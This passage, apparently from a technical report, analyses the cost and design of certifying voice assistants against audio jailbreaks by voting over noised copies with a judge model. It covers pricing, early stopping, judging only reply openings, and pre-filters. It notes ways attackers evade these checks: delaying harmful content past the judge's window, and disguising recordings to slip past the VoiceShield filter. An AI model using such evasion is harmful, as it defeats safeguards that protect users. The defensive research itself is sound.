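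| Model | Audio in | Repeated (cached) audio in | Audio out | Text out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-realtime-2.1 | $32 | $0.40 | $64 | $24 |
| gpt-realtime-2.1-mini | $10 | $0.30 | $20 | $2.40 |

If a request takes 100 audio tokens and the spoken reply takes 400, one reply from the larger model costs 2.9 cents, ten cost 29 cents, and a certificate from 1,000 copies costs $29. With the smaller model, the same amounts would be 0.9 cents, 9 cents and $9. The judge and the conversation history cost extra.

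The judge can work from text, so only the chosen reply needs to be spoken. If each reply took 100 text tokens instead of 400 audio tokens, ten copies on the larger model would cost about 6 cents, plus the cost of reading the chosen reply aloud. The guarantee still holds as long as the spoken words exactly match the text the judge labeled.

The discount for repeated audio makes it cheaper to certify only the newest recording. All the copies share the same earlier conversation, which costs one eightieth of the normal rate on the larger model. An operator who wants to certify the whole conversation has to add fresh noise to every earlier recording too, and so pays the full rate for each copy.

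GPT-Live is billed by time, at $0.05 per active minute, so ten parallel sessions would cost 50 cents a minute.

At these prices, an operator would probably certify a set of test requests rather than live traffic. Cohen and colleagues certified 500 ImageNet photographs. With 1,000 copies each, 500 spoken requests would need half a million replies, which would cost about $14,400 as speech or $2,800 as text under the same assumptions. This would estimate how many similar requests could be certified, but it would not certify any request a user makes later.

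### Stopping early

In a vote over nine copies, five matching labels decide the outcome, so the vote can stop there without weakening the protection. If the copies run one after another, the vote ends after 5.3 copies on average when 95% of them lead to a refusal, and after 7.5 when refusal and compliance are equally likely. If the copies run in parallel, the operator can cancel those still running once five labels match, so one long reply doesn't delay the vote. The reply the user hears may change slightly, because short replies finish first and are more likely to be among those the system can choose from.

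Rejecting a request at the first refusal saves even more computation when the request is harmful. If the assistant has an 80% chance of refusing each copy, the first refusal comes after 1.25 copies on average. The rule saves nothing on harmless requests, because the system has to check that the assistant complies with all nine copies.

Stopping early while computing a certificate needs more care, because the Clopper-Pearson bound is valid only if the operator fixes the number of copies in advance. Suppose an operator draws 40 copies, discards the run unless all 40 give the same result, and tries again up to 100 times. The risk of a false certificate then rises from 0.1% to as much as 9.5%.

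An operator can check the results more than once by planning the checks in advance and dividing the allowed risk of error among them. For example, an operator who needs a radius of only $\sigma$ could check after 44 copies and continue to 1,000 if they are not unanimous, allowing each check a risk of 0.0005. The total risk stays at 0.001, and the first check needs only four more copies than a single planned test. If 99.9% of copies lead to a refusal, the process stops at 44 copies 96% of the time. Seferis and colleagues mention more refined adaptive methods for finding the smallest sample sufficient for a given radius.

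An operator can give up early without risking a false certificate, because abstaining issues no certificate. Seferis and colleagues point out that a few copies were enough to predict that prompt 7, which mostly produced harmful replies, would fail.

### Judging only the opening

Most refusals are recognizable from their first few words, so the judge could label only the first 20 tokens of each reply. The model could then stop there on every copy except the one the user will hear. Those 20 tokens probably take about 1.2 seconds, based on a straight line through Feng and colleagues' averages for refusals and answers. With 0.6 seconds for the judge, the vote on a harmless request would end after roughly 1.9 seconds instead of 6.3, and the assistant could then stream the rest of the chosen reply as usual. The model's total time for ten copies would fall from 54 seconds to about 16.

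The theorem still applies, but the certificate now covers only the label of the opening. A reply that begins "I'm sorry, I shouldn't" and goes on to give full instructions counts as a refusal. To certify whole replies, the operator would have to count every such case as a miss by the judge and include it in the correction for judge errors. People would have to read complete replies to measure the miss rate. An attacker who knows where the judge stops reading also has good reason to delay the harmful part.

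### Voting on suspicious requests only

A fast filter could select which requests go to a vote. If it sent one request in ten to a ten-copy vote and the rest were answered normally, the average would be 1.9 copies per request. In Feng and colleagues' tests, the VoiceShield filter took 0.14 seconds. For requests that every model refused, it cut the average time from 2.8 to 2.0 seconds, because it blocked 46% of them before the model replied.

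The filter becomes the weak point, because an attacker only has to make the recording look harmless to it for the assistant to answer once, without a vote. The vote's certificate doesn't cover those requests. Getting past the filter is a realistic possibility, since VoiceShield hardly reduced the success of searches over speaking styles.

The operator would also have to smooth the filter to keep a guarantee for the whole system. If the smoothed filter is certified to flag a harmful request within one radius, and the smoothed assistant is certified to refuse it within another, both guarantees hold within the smaller radius. The chance that at least one of them is wrong is at most the sum of their error risks. Smoothing the filter adds little time because the filter can process a thousand copies in sequence in a little over two minutes, compared with 50 minutes for the assistant and its judge.

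Choosing which requests to vote on by their consequences avoids the problem. If the system requires a vote before every payment, disguising the recording can't bypass the vote, because the payment itself triggers it.

### Moving the noise into training

Shamsaie and Modarressi add the noise during training, so their agent needs no extra copies or judge and responds without added delay. They report that training takes about 1.4 times as long with the noise and 3.4 times as long with attacked recordings. Their training run took about five days on 32 H100 GPUs, so the noise accounts for roughly 46 GPU-days. Based on Feng and colleagues' times, ten-copy voting takes about 28 extra seconds of computing per request. Ignoring the differences in hardware, voting would use as much extra computing as the noise training after something like 100,000 requests.

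Without a vote over noised copies, the operator gives up the certificate. If the operator holds a vote, training with noise can reduce the number of copies needed for a certificate. It cannot increase the largest radius that a given number of copies can certify, but it can raise $p$, so that more requests come close to that radius. At $p = 0.95$, a request has a 10% chance of passing the 44-copy check for a radius of $\sigma$. If training raised $p$ to 0.999 at the same noise level, the chance would be 96%, and the operator would rarely need the full 1,000 copies.
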